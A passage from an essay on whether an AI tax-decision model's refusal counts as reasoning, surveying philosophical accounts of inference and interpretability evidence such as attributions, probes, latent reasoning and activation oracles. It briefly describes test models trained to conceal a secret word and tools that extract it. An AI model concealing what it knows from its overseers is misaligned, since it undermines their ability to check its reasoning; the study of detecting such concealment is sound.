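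Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also exclude a fixed routine that goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet", because its rule is only about rain. A rule of inference, such as the one that leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", works whatever p and q are about.

This account is the most useful to the engineers, because it concerns what causes what inside a system and what would happen in other cases. A list of features alone would not satisfy it, because "the taxpayer was in hospital and her accountant was not" could activate the same features as "the accountant was in hospital and the taxpayer was not", and only one of these sentences supports Reid's request. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also assume that minds contain sentence-like representations, which some researchers deny even for human minds.

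Their standard may be too strict for tax law. An officer who subtracts Reid's three weeks in hospital from her five-month delay uses a rule about time, not a rule of pure logic, and a court would hardly object to that. But he should be able to apply the same rule to a taxpayer who spent ten weeks in hospital.

### A machine that looks up every answer

All these accounts make reasoning depend on how an output comes about. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block uses an imaginary machine to argue that a system could always answer sensibly without reasoning. A team of programmers lists every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies make sense. They might keep those replies consistent by writing what one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks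 one at random and prints its next line. After the person's next sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and it continues this way until the conversation ends.

This machine could hold a sensible conversation about anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

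The machine does not meet any of the accounts of reasoning given so far. It does not take one thing to support another, it is not ready to correct a reply, and it applies no rule that depends on how the parts of a sentence combine. If tax officers had written the list, there would be reasoning behind Reid's refusal, but the officers would have done it in advance, as people did under the NDIS scheme.

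Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many replies. Even if the person talking to it had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each turn, a conversation with ten turns could go 10³⁰ different ways. A language model with billions of weights cannot store that many replies, so it must generalise. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that once people accept that language models do more than parrot their training data, little further argument is needed to show that they can infer. The paper's standard for inference is modest, requiring only that a model make reasonably good inferences in many domains by something more than memorisation.

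That is a good argument about language models in general, but a model that can reason may still handle a common kind of letter by something close to lookup.

Block argues only that one kind of internal processing rules out intelligence, and he admits he cannot say exactly what "richness" the machine lacks. He also thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny that Martians were intelligent just because their minds worked differently from ours. So the ATO would not have to show that its model works the way an officer does. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is correct, the ATO could learn a lot by sending the model many altered versions of Reid's letter, but the single word "refuse" is too little behaviour to judge by.

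A thermostat is a much simpler case, closer to the script that counts days and looks for an attachment. The room temperature and the dial setting cause its output, but it does not work anything out. It has no contents to operate on and no answer to check.

### What "mental" adds

The majority in Pintarich required a mental process, and philosophers disagree about what makes a process mental. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces current disputes over language models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

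Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles, that is, by their causes and effects. The belief that Reid's illness does not explain her delay would be, roughly, a state that arises from reading her letter, makes a refusal more likely, and disappears if a doctor's certificate arrives. A functionalist would count a state inside a language model as mental if it had this role, including the belief's many links to other beliefs and to goals.

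Block doubts that causal roles are enough. Critics of functionalism imagine a network of tiny people who operate a body and reproduce the causal organisation of a human mind, and many of these critics deny that the body has a mind of its own. Some functionalists reply that hidden differences cannot matter if they don't affect behaviour. Block uses his example of stored conversations to argue that such differences can matter.

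Other philosophers require consciousness or understanding. Boghossian limits his account to reasoning in which a person is aware, or can become aware, of why she moves from some beliefs to others. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply with ordinary examples of unconscious inference. Someone absorbed in a book does not consciously notice the front door opening, but later finds herself believing that her roommate is home, because she knows that the only other person with a key is abroad. Such examples make it hard to insist that every inference is conscious, but they don't rule out the view that only a conscious being can make one. Some philosophers hold that no program could be enough for thought, because thought depends on causal powers that brains have and programs as such do not.

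Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, notes that people predict each other's behaviour by assuming that others have beliefs and desires and act sensibly on them. He argues that if this strategy reliably predicts a wide range of a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs. The strategy technically works for a lectern, which one could describe as wanting to stay where it is, but it predicts nothing about the lectern that people did not already know.

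Dennett grants a thermostat, half in jest, about half a dozen beliefs, but notes that the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little makes its states about heat. Suppose engineers gave it a way to see people shivering, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the job of buying its own fuel. Its states would then play many more roles, and it would be much harder to interpret them as being about anything other than heat. A test that seems to concern only behaviour therefore also restricts what can be inside the system.

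*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* sensibly adds that it is worth explaining an animal's behaviour by what it wants and thinks if the animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different cues, and no single mechanical explanation covers just those cases. A single mechanism does explain a thermostat's responses. A feature in the ATO's model that responds only to missing attachments would be like the thermostat. A state that responds to a hospital bill, a doctor's certificate or a remark about months off work, and affects how the model handles both payment plans and interest, would more plausibly be about illness.

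Interpretability can contribute to some of these disputes. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an ideal case in which investigators know a system's full algorithmic state and the relevant facts about its environment, and have a complete theory of what it takes to have beliefs and desires. They could then work out which beliefs and desires the system has. Measuring activations reveals part of the algorithmic state, but the theory has to come mostly from elsewhere.

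Measurements are most useful to a functionalist, because they can show what activates an internal state and what the state causes. For Dennett, the main evidence would be outputs across many letters, though the model's internals could show whether a simple mechanism accounts for them all. Activations cannot show whether a model is conscious without an accepted theory connecting activations to consciousness. No finding about what a network computes would persuade someone who thinks computation is never enough for reasoning.

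*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends going beyond the yes-or-no question of whether these models understand and developing concepts that fit their "strange minds". *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) proposes treating reasoning in language models as inference under uncertainty and studying its measurable properties. Both are good suggestions for researchers, but a court deciding whether Reid's refusal stands has to answer yes or no. It can still break the question into parts, some of which are easier to test.

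### Five claims about an output

The ATO might make any of five claims about the refusal:

1. A feature influenced the output.
2. The network represented a relevant fact.
3. The network computed an intermediate conclusion and used it.
4. It did so by an inference that holds across cases.
5. This was a mental process that reached a conclusion on the question to be decided.

Each claim brings the ATO closer to what Pintarich requires, and none of them guarantees the next.

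A feature can influence an output without representing a relevant fact. Suppose that refusals in the model's training data tended to follow short letters. A feature that responds to short letters could then make "refuse" more likely, even though the length of Reid's letter has no bearing on whether she should pay the interest. The model could also represent her three weeks in hospital but output "refuse" without using that fact. Evidence for claim 2 therefore does not establish claim 1 about the same fact, and the ATO would need to prove both.

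**Relevant facts without an intermediate conclusion.** The model might represent and use both the hospital stay and the five-month delay without relating them. For example, any mention of hospital might take one point off a refusal score, and any delay of more than three months might add three. Reid's letter would then score two, and the model would refuse her. A taxpayer who spent the whole five months in hospital would get the same score, because the model never computes how much of the delay the illness explains.

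**An intermediate conclusion without a general inference.** Block's machine could be modified to use two tables. The first pairs each stored letter with "illness explains the delay" or "illness does not explain the delay", and the second pairs those results with "cancel" and "refuse". If an engineer switched the first table's result for Reid's letter, the output would change, so the machine uses its intermediate conclusion. But it looked that conclusion up. A system with a general method would subtract her 21 days in hospital from a delay of about 150 days and find 129 days unexplained. If she had spent 140 days in hospital, it would find 10, even if it had never processed such a letter.

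A system can make a general inference without a mental process about the right question. A spreadsheet can do this subtraction for any dates and print "refuse" whenever more than 60 days remain unexplained, but few people would call that a mental process. A functionalist could point out that the number 129 in a spreadsheet cell has almost none of the connections that a belief about Reid's illness would have.

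The process would also have to settle the matter that section 8AAG leaves open. *Deciding as Intentional Action* (Shepherd, 2014) describes a common view on which a person sets out to settle an open question about what to do, and decides by forming an intention to do one thing. Deliberating first requires the ability to recombine ideas and to call them up without a prompt from the surroundings. Shepherd points out that a system doing both at random would only be letting its mind wander, whereas deliberation has a goal. Some philosophers he discusses think even human decisions are closer to rational reflexes than to actions, so a court should be careful not to demand more control from a model than officers have.

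Even a model that met everyone's standard for having a mind could reach a conclusion about the wrong question, as Celantano did when he settled only the date for payment.

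## Evidence about which features drove the output

The ATO's list of two features came from an attribution tool, so it is mainly evidence about whether those features influenced the output. Common attribution methods calculate different things, so what an attribution proves depends on the method used.

### Gradients and saliency maps

The simplest attribution method calculates a gradient. For Dana Reid's letter, the engineers would calculate how fast the model's score for "refuse" changes as one input number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. In an image, the inputs are pixels, and a saliency map shows the pixels with steep gradients as bright spots. In a letter, the engineers can combine the gradients for the numbers that represent each word, and highlight words instead.

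A gradient measures only the effect of a very small change in an input, so it can be zero even for an obvious cause of the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises and then levels off. Suppose a refusal score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first month a payment is late and then stays at 1. Reid paid five months late. One more day would not change her score, so the gradient for the delay is zero, even though she would have scored 0 if she had paid on time.

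Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline, such as the same letter with no delay. The tool moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *x* is the real input, *x'* is the baseline, *F* is the score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first month and 0 for the other four, so the average slope is 1/5. Multiplying by five months gives the delay an attribution of 1, the whole difference between the two scores. Attributions from this method always add up to that difference, a property called completeness.

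### Shapley values

Another popular method comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a group's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them as the basis for SHAP, which treats the features as the members and the output as the earnings. The share of feature *i* is:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

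*F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *f(S)* is the output when the system has only the features in *S*. The square brackets contain the change in output when *i* joins *S*. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders, with features joining one at a time, in which the members of *S* and no others come before *i*. A Shapley value is therefore the average change a feature makes to the output, over every order in which the features could join.

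Consider a system that grants a request (output 1) only if the taxpayer shows both hardship and a blameless delay, and otherwise refuses it (output 0). A taxpayer shows both. If the tool treats a feature that has not yet joined as "not shown", there are two orders to average:

| Order | Change from hardship | Change from blameless delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hardship joins first | 0 | 1 |
| Blameless delay joins first | 1 | 0 |
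| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each feature gets 1/2, which seems fair because the request needed both.

The credit that Shapley values give each feature depends on what the tool puts in place of a missing feature. If a model grants a request only when a taxpayer shows both hardship and a blameless delay, and the tool treats missing features as absent, each feature gets half the credit for a granted request. Lundberg and Lee's definition instead uses the average output over the values that the missing feature might have had. If half of all taxpayers show hardship and half, independently, show a blameless delay, a quarter of all requests would succeed. The two features then split the remaining three quarters, so each gets 3/8. The choice of method matters too. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the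 credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss this example, concede that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

### A rule and a table with the same answers

Now suppose a second system stores a table with four rows, one for each combination of hardship and blameless delay, with "grant" or "refuse" beside each. It finds the matching row and prints the answer without applying the two conditions. The Shapley formula uses only a system's outputs for various inputs. This system's outputs match those of the rule in every case, so its Shapley values are also 1/2 and 1/2. Shapley values for the inputs therefore cannot show whether a system reasoned or looked up the answer, as Block's machine did.

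Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a virtue. They require an attribution method to give identical results for any two networks that always produce the same outputs, which they call implementation invariance. The requirement makes sense for someone who wants to know which inputs contributed to an output, regardless of how the network is built. But after Pintarich, the ATO has to prove how the system reached its output. Some older methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, do not meet the requirement and can give different results for two networks with the same outputs. However, the difference comes from how these methods pass scores back through the layers, and there is no reason to think it reflects any reasoning.

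A score of 1/2 for each feature does not identify the system's rule. A system that grants a request if the taxpayer shows either hardship or a blameless delay also gives each feature 1/2 when she shows both, because whichever feature is added first gets all the credit. A system that adds half a point for each feature gives the same scores. These three systems would treat a taxpayer who shows only hardship differently, which anyone could discover by testing them on such a case.

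### Attribution to features inside the network

The ATO's tool attributed the refusal to features inside the model. To do this, a tool can treat the features at one layer as inputs to the rest of the network. If the "no hardship shown" feature is active at strength 5 and the refusal score rises by 0.4 per unit of strength, the tool might estimate the feature's contribution as 5 × 0.4 = 2. It can also use integrated gradients or Shapley values at that layer.

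The argument about the table doesn't apply to this kind of attribution, because two networks with the same outputs may have different internal features, and the tool can then return different lists of features for them. A network that applies the rule might have one feature for hardship, one for a blameless delay and a later one for "both conditions met", while a network that works like the table might have a feature for each row. In principle, an investigator could use the lists to tell the two networks apart.

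The features' names may not show this difference. The feature for the table's "yes, yes" row is active exactly when a taxpayer shows both hardship and a blameless delay. Someone who looked at the texts that activate it would probably call it "both conditions met", the same name as the conclusion in the network that applies the rule. The two networks produce these features differently, but a list of the features that drove the output leaves that out.

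The earlier problem also applies to the layers after the one the tool examines. If the tool's method satisfies implementation invariance, its attributions depend only on the inputs and outputs of those later layers. The attributions would be identical whether those layers drew a conclusion from "late payment" and "no hardship shown" or matched the pair to a stored answer. Researchers try to address this with attribution graphs, which trace links between features across many layers.

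Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, that sparse autoencoders do not give a unique set of features. If engineers train several independently, individual features may differ between them, though the larger groups of directions they occupy tend to recur. Another training run might have split "no hardship shown" into "no documents attached" and "no mention of money", which would sound much less like an officer's finding. Hu and colleagues also distinguish between showing that a component matters and knowing what it does. They suggest stating in advance what operation a component is supposed to perform, then testing what follows. The ATO's engineers made no such prediction about "no hardship shown".

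### Explanations of random networks

An attribution can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, when researchers often judged saliency maps by eye. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, with random ones, starting at the output and working back through the layers. A saliency map that reflects what the network learned should change as the weights are randomized.

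Maps based on plain gradients changed when the researchers randomised the network, as did maps from GradCAM, a method that highlights broad regions of an image. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps however much of the network was randomised. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, were soon unrelated to the originals.

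Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of their training images by memorising them, but did no better than guessing on new images. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. An edge detector, which finds outlines without using a network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps, so a map of a bird may look right simply because it traces the bird's edges.

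*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the images and the task, so they do not settle whether a particular method is reliable. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified check that used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) extends the worry beyond images. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent activity related to the people's emotions, because it tested many places in the brain without allowing for coincidences. Méloux and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. When they fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of its activations correlated with whether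 a review was positive. A routine statistical correction would remove these correlations, as it would for the salmon.

The next experiment by Méloux and colleagues is harder to dismiss. Using 1,000 sentences, they trained probes to read a review's sentiment from the activations of the real BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. The probes on the real model easily beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than the probes on the random copies at any layer. Neither experiment used attribution, for which the researchers rely on earlier work such as the 2018 checks. But their remedy of running a method on random networks as well, to see whether the real result stands out, applies to any method. Twenty random copies are enough for a significant result at the usual 5 per cent level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

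For Reid's letter, the engineers could measure how well the tool's attributions predict the effect of removing each feature, then repeat the measurement on scrambled copies of the model. If the attributions predicted better on the real model, the list would be more credible as a list of drivers. That result would not help the ATO show that the network reasoned, because a network that had learned a lookup table would also differ from a random one. Méloux and colleagues warn, separately from the problem of chance findings, that the quantity someone measures may not be the one their claim is about.

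They also show how redundancy can hide the parts that matter. In their smallest example, two internal parts copy the same input, and the output is on if either part is on. Removing just one part doesn't change the output, so a tool that removes parts one at a time would rate both as irrelevant. If "late payment" and "no documents attached" were each enough for a refusal, such a tool could miss both.

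### Attributions and guesses

Reid might want to know whether a longer stay in hospital would have helped her. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied questions of this kind, about what a model would do if one feature changed. Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and also linear, which means that if a model just adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients are both. For networks of even moderate complexity, anyone who relies on such attributions alone faces this limit:

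$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the guaranteed rate at which a test detects a behaviour in models that have it, and specificity is the guaranteed rate at which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

Feature attributions can fail to show how changing a feature would change the output, largely because of completeness, the requirement that attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its output for a baseline. Suppose a model gives a taxpayer with no hospital stay a 20 per cent chance of success. The chance drops to 10 per cent for a one-week stay, returns to 20 per cent at three weeks and reaches 60 per cent at ten. If the baseline is no stay and nothing else differs, a three-week stay gets an attribution of 0.20 − 0.20 = 0, even though a ten-week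 stay would have raised the chance to 60 per cent. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the real input and any attribution, some model has both. A zero attribution therefore does not show that a feature makes no difference, and a positive one does not show that more of the feature would raise the output.

Attributions might work better on trained networks than on the ones in a proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and picked 20 examples, then used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as plain gradients, sometimes did much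 better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

The experiments used small networks that did not process letters, so they do not show that the ATO's list is wrong. The theorem doesn't show this either, only that attributions alone cannot guarantee a right answer without further assumptions about the model. Most methods work well on models that are simple weighted sums. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), however, argues that attribution to single features can fail on very simple functions if the features are correlated, as "hospital" and "surgery" would be in taxpayers' letters. It proposes attributing outputs to groups of features instead.

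Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing features more directly, by changing the input and running the model again. In one of their examples, which checks whether ten features affect a fairly smooth model, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect over 90 per cent of real effects with no false alarms. Reid's questions are narrower. The engineers could change "three weeks" to "twenty weeks", or attach a medical certificate, and see what the model outputs. I would trust a few dozen such runs over any attribution score for the original letter.

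### The letter "R"

Attribution is most useful when it reveals that an output depends on a feature it should not depend on. During the pandemic, several groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks on similar data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their 408 positive images came mostly from figures in scientific publications, and their 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources would therefore distinguish positive images from negative ones.

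DeGrave and colleagues studied neural networks that predict COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from sources outside their training data. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The researchers then swapped markers between positive and negative images. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping markers changed the output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. The experiment confirmed that the markers affected the output, which the saliency maps had only suggested.

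A team at Oregon State University found the same kind of fault in another network (*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, 2021). The team's attribution method highlighted a printed character in the corner of some X-rays. When the team blurred the chest and left the character visible, the network still classified the image as COVID-19. Frandzel (2022), in *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks*, identifies the character as a large "R", which marks the patient's right side. Removing such characters from the training data made the networks considerably better at classifying new images.

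If a hospital had said that this network diagnosed a patient from the condition of her lungs, the blurred X-ray would have refuted that claim. Suppose the ATO tells Reid that the model refused her request because three weeks in hospital cannot explain a five-month delay. She could run a similar test by changing the hospital stay in her letter to five months. If the model were still just as likely to refuse, but cancelled the interest when "plasterer" was changed to "accountant", that would be strong evidence against the ATO's stated reason. Deleting the hospital stay would be a poor test, because a model that had reasoned as the ATO says would also refuse a letter with no illness in it.

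A list of drivers with nothing improper in it is much weaker evidence in the ATO's favour. On the Oregon State team's X-rays, GradCAM was too coarse to isolate the character and highlighted only the chest area, which would have reassured a doctor. The team also searched 5,000 ordinary photographs for small regions that were each enough for a confident classification, and about 30 per cent had more than one. A single map can therefore show a legitimate driver and omit another that would have been enough on its own.

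Finding that an improper feature drove an output does not prove that the network ignored everything else. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* describes maps that highlighted both signs of disease and irrelevant items such as monitor wires. A model's output about Reid could likewise depend on both her occupation and her illness.

Attribution can establish one of the five claims the ATO might make, that a feature influenced the output, provided the engineers confirm it by changing the feature. It gives some support to the claim that the network represented a relevant fact. If changing "three weeks" to "twenty weeks" changes the output, information about those words must have passed through the activations, but the model may have responded to the word "twenty" without representing how long Reid was ill. Attribution does not support the claims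 about an intermediate conclusion, a general inference or a mental process, because it can correctly identify the features that influenced the output even if the model does none of these things.

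## Evidence about what the network represented

The engineers can check whether the model represented the length of Dana Reid's hospital stay by looking for it in the activations, usually with a probe.

### Training and scoring a probe

The engineers would first need labelled examples. They might collect 2,000 letters that mention a hospital stay, ask staff to mark each stay as longer or shorter than a month, and record the model's activations at the end of each letter. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

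$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)}}$$

Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts **w** and *b* on 1,500 of the letters until the probabilities fit the staff's marks, but leaves the model unchanged. The probe's score is its accuracy on the other 500. If 80 per cent of the stays are short, a probe that always answers "short" scores 80 per cent, so only a score well above that is informative.

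If every long stay in the training letters appears with the word "twenty" or "thirty", the probe may just learn those words. The engineers would learn more by training it on letters that count weeks and testing it on letters that give dates of admission and discharge.

Even then, a good score doesn't show whether the model or the probe calculated the length of the stay from the dates. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if activations preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. This is a serious problem for the ATO, because its engineers' probe might have made the inference that the ATO wants to credit to the model.

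### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task. They studied probes that read the activations for each word in a sentence and say whether it is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe should be able to predict them only by memorising the tag for each word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

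$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

Suppose a probe gets 90 per cent of the real tags right and 85 per cent of the random ones, so its selectivity is only 5 points. A probe that memorises this well could have memorised most of the real tags too, so its score on them is weak evidence that the network represents grammar. That score would be much stronger evidence if the probe had got only 50 per cent of the random tags right.

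Hewitt and Liang found a similar case with ELMo, an early language model. A probe with an extra layer of neurons scored 97.3 per cent on real tags and 92.8 per cent on random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 per cent, a selectivity of 26 points. Someone who looked only at accuracy on the real tags would have thought the two probes equally informative.

Two papers question the use of selectivity to judge probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English, whereas the control task always gives it the same tag. This makes the control an unnaturally simple memorisation task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison,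 although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. It questions whether the probe alone is responsible for learning random labels. Low selectivity is a good reason for doubt, but it does not measure how much a network represents.

Researchers now also design controls for the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would restore a correct answer when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising how early a state came. The researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Similarly, a probe for long hospital stays might just detect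 long letters, which the engineers could check by shuffling the staff's marks among letters of equal length.

None of these controls detects when a probe does the arithmetic itself. Suppose one of the model's activations equals the length of Reid's delay, 150 days, and another equals her hospital stay, 21 days. A linear probe with weights of 1 and −1 would output 129, the days of delay her illness doesn't explain, even if the model never related the two facts. The probe would also do badly on random labels, so it would score high on selectivity.

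### Othello

The best-known case of a probe finding something substantial is a network that plays the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules, and it learned to predict legal moves almost without error. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so the list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

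Li's team trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with an extra layer were highly accurate, and much more accurate than the same probes on a network with random weights. This did not rule out the possibility that the more powerful probes were computing the board state themselves, so the researchers edited the activations until a probe classified a disc as the opposite colour. The network's predictions then mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board, even for positions that no real game could reach. The network was therefore using a representation very close to the one the probes had found.

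In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes work if they are trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect whether a disc was black or white, so a failed probe is poor evidence that information is missing. In 2024 another group of researchers examined how the network computes the state of the board and concluded that it relies on many local rules, each covering a few squares, instead of one general procedure. A network can evidently represent a situation accurately, and act on it, without reasoning about it as a person would.

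Othello is also an unusually easy case because a computer can generate millions of games and record the true state of every square after every move. There is no comparable record of correct answers for whether an illness excuses a late payment.

### Patterns in hidden reasoning

Researchers have also looked for signs of reasoning in models built to reason without words. These latent reasoning models feed their own activations back in as the next input instead of writing each step in tokens. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, estimate that a token carries about 15 bits of information, while one internal state of 2,560 numbers can carry about 41,000. But nobody can read these internal steps, which researchers call latent thoughts.

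*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* re-examines two such models, Coconut and CODI, in which earlier researchers had reported readable patterns. Coconut learns by gradually replacing written reasoning steps with latent thoughts, while CODI learns to compress written reasoning into them. In the study, both were trained on top of GPT-2 small, an old, very small language model, with six latent thoughts per problem. One task was to follow a chain of links through a network of made-up categories, and the other was school arithmetic.

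Coconut's latent thoughts reportedly resembled a search. After each one, researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the categories it could have reached by then. The probability increasingly settled on categories that led to the target, as if the model were exploring several routes at once and dropping the bad ones. CODI reportedly used its latent thoughts as a scratchpad, since researchers who translated them into the nearest words often found the intermediate results of the calculation.

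The study's main control had the same staged training as Coconut, but used learned placeholder tokens where Coconut feeds its activations back. It showed the same "search" as Coconut. A version of Coconut with partly mixed-up training stages showed the reverse pattern, even though it fed its activations back. The control also produced more "scratchpad" matches overall than CODI did. In every model, the order of the latent thoughts matched the order of the written steps much less closely for later steps.

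The researchers then removed the latent thoughts altogether and measured each model's accuracy:

| Model | Links, with thoughts | Links, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Placeholder tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

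Coconut appeared to search on the links task, but it did just as well on that task without any latent thoughts. It clearly needed them for arithmetic, yet the mixed-stage version did better at arithmetic without them, which is hard to reconcile with any simple explanation of their function.

A model might use its thoughts even if it can manage without them. To test this, the researchers ran a model on one problem, then on a second with a different answer, and copied activations from the first run into the second. On the links task, copying the thoughts did almost nothing to restore the first answer, whereas copying the activations for the problem's text largely restored it. On arithmetic, copying all the thoughts together worked best for both versions of Coconut and for CODI. The researchers also amplified the parts of the thoughts to which the models' training error was most sensitive. On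 the links task, this changed the answers of Coconut and the placeholder model significantly more often than amplifying random parts did, so those thoughts could affect the output even though the models did not need them.

The study concludes that latent thoughts are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". Its models are small and each was trained on a single task. Some results changed when the researchers repeated the work on a newer model, Llama 3.2; for example, CODI's scratchpad pattern disappeared. Coconut clearly used its latent thoughts to do arithmetic, so the results do not show that these models never reason. But if the ATO's engineers found "21 days", then "150 days", then "129 days" in successive steps of the model's processing, they would still not know whether the refusal depended on any of them.

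### Tools that turn activations into sentences

Engineers can use a probe to answer only one question, which they must choose in advance, but several newer tools produce ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models in *Activation Oracles* to take another model's activations as input and answer plain-English questions about them. The training set had about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive or which words came just before the activations.

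A harder test used 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. An oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. The word did not appear in the text, so the oracle could not have copied it. Karvonen and colleagues warn, however, that oracles often give an answer even when they have little information to base it on. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) note in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that the answers also come without any measure of confidence. They got the most reliable results by listing the possible answers and having the oracle score each one.

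An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge instead of the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two older tools of this type on factual questions. With Llama 3, a model given the original text and the question but no activations got 64 per cent right, the same as the better of the two tools. In another experiment, the describing model had learned facts about invented people that the examined model did not know, so a faithful tool should have scored zero. The two tools scored between 12 and 50 per cent, depending on the fact.

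Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did somewhat better on a related test, where the facts were available only to the model under examination, but most got only about 14 per cent right. The danger in Reid's case is that an oracle could recover the gist of her letter from the activations, infer for itself that three weeks in hospital do not explain five months, and present this as the examined model's conclusion.

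Natural language autoencoders describe a network's activations without needing a question about them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt activation accurate, but does not directly reward true ones.

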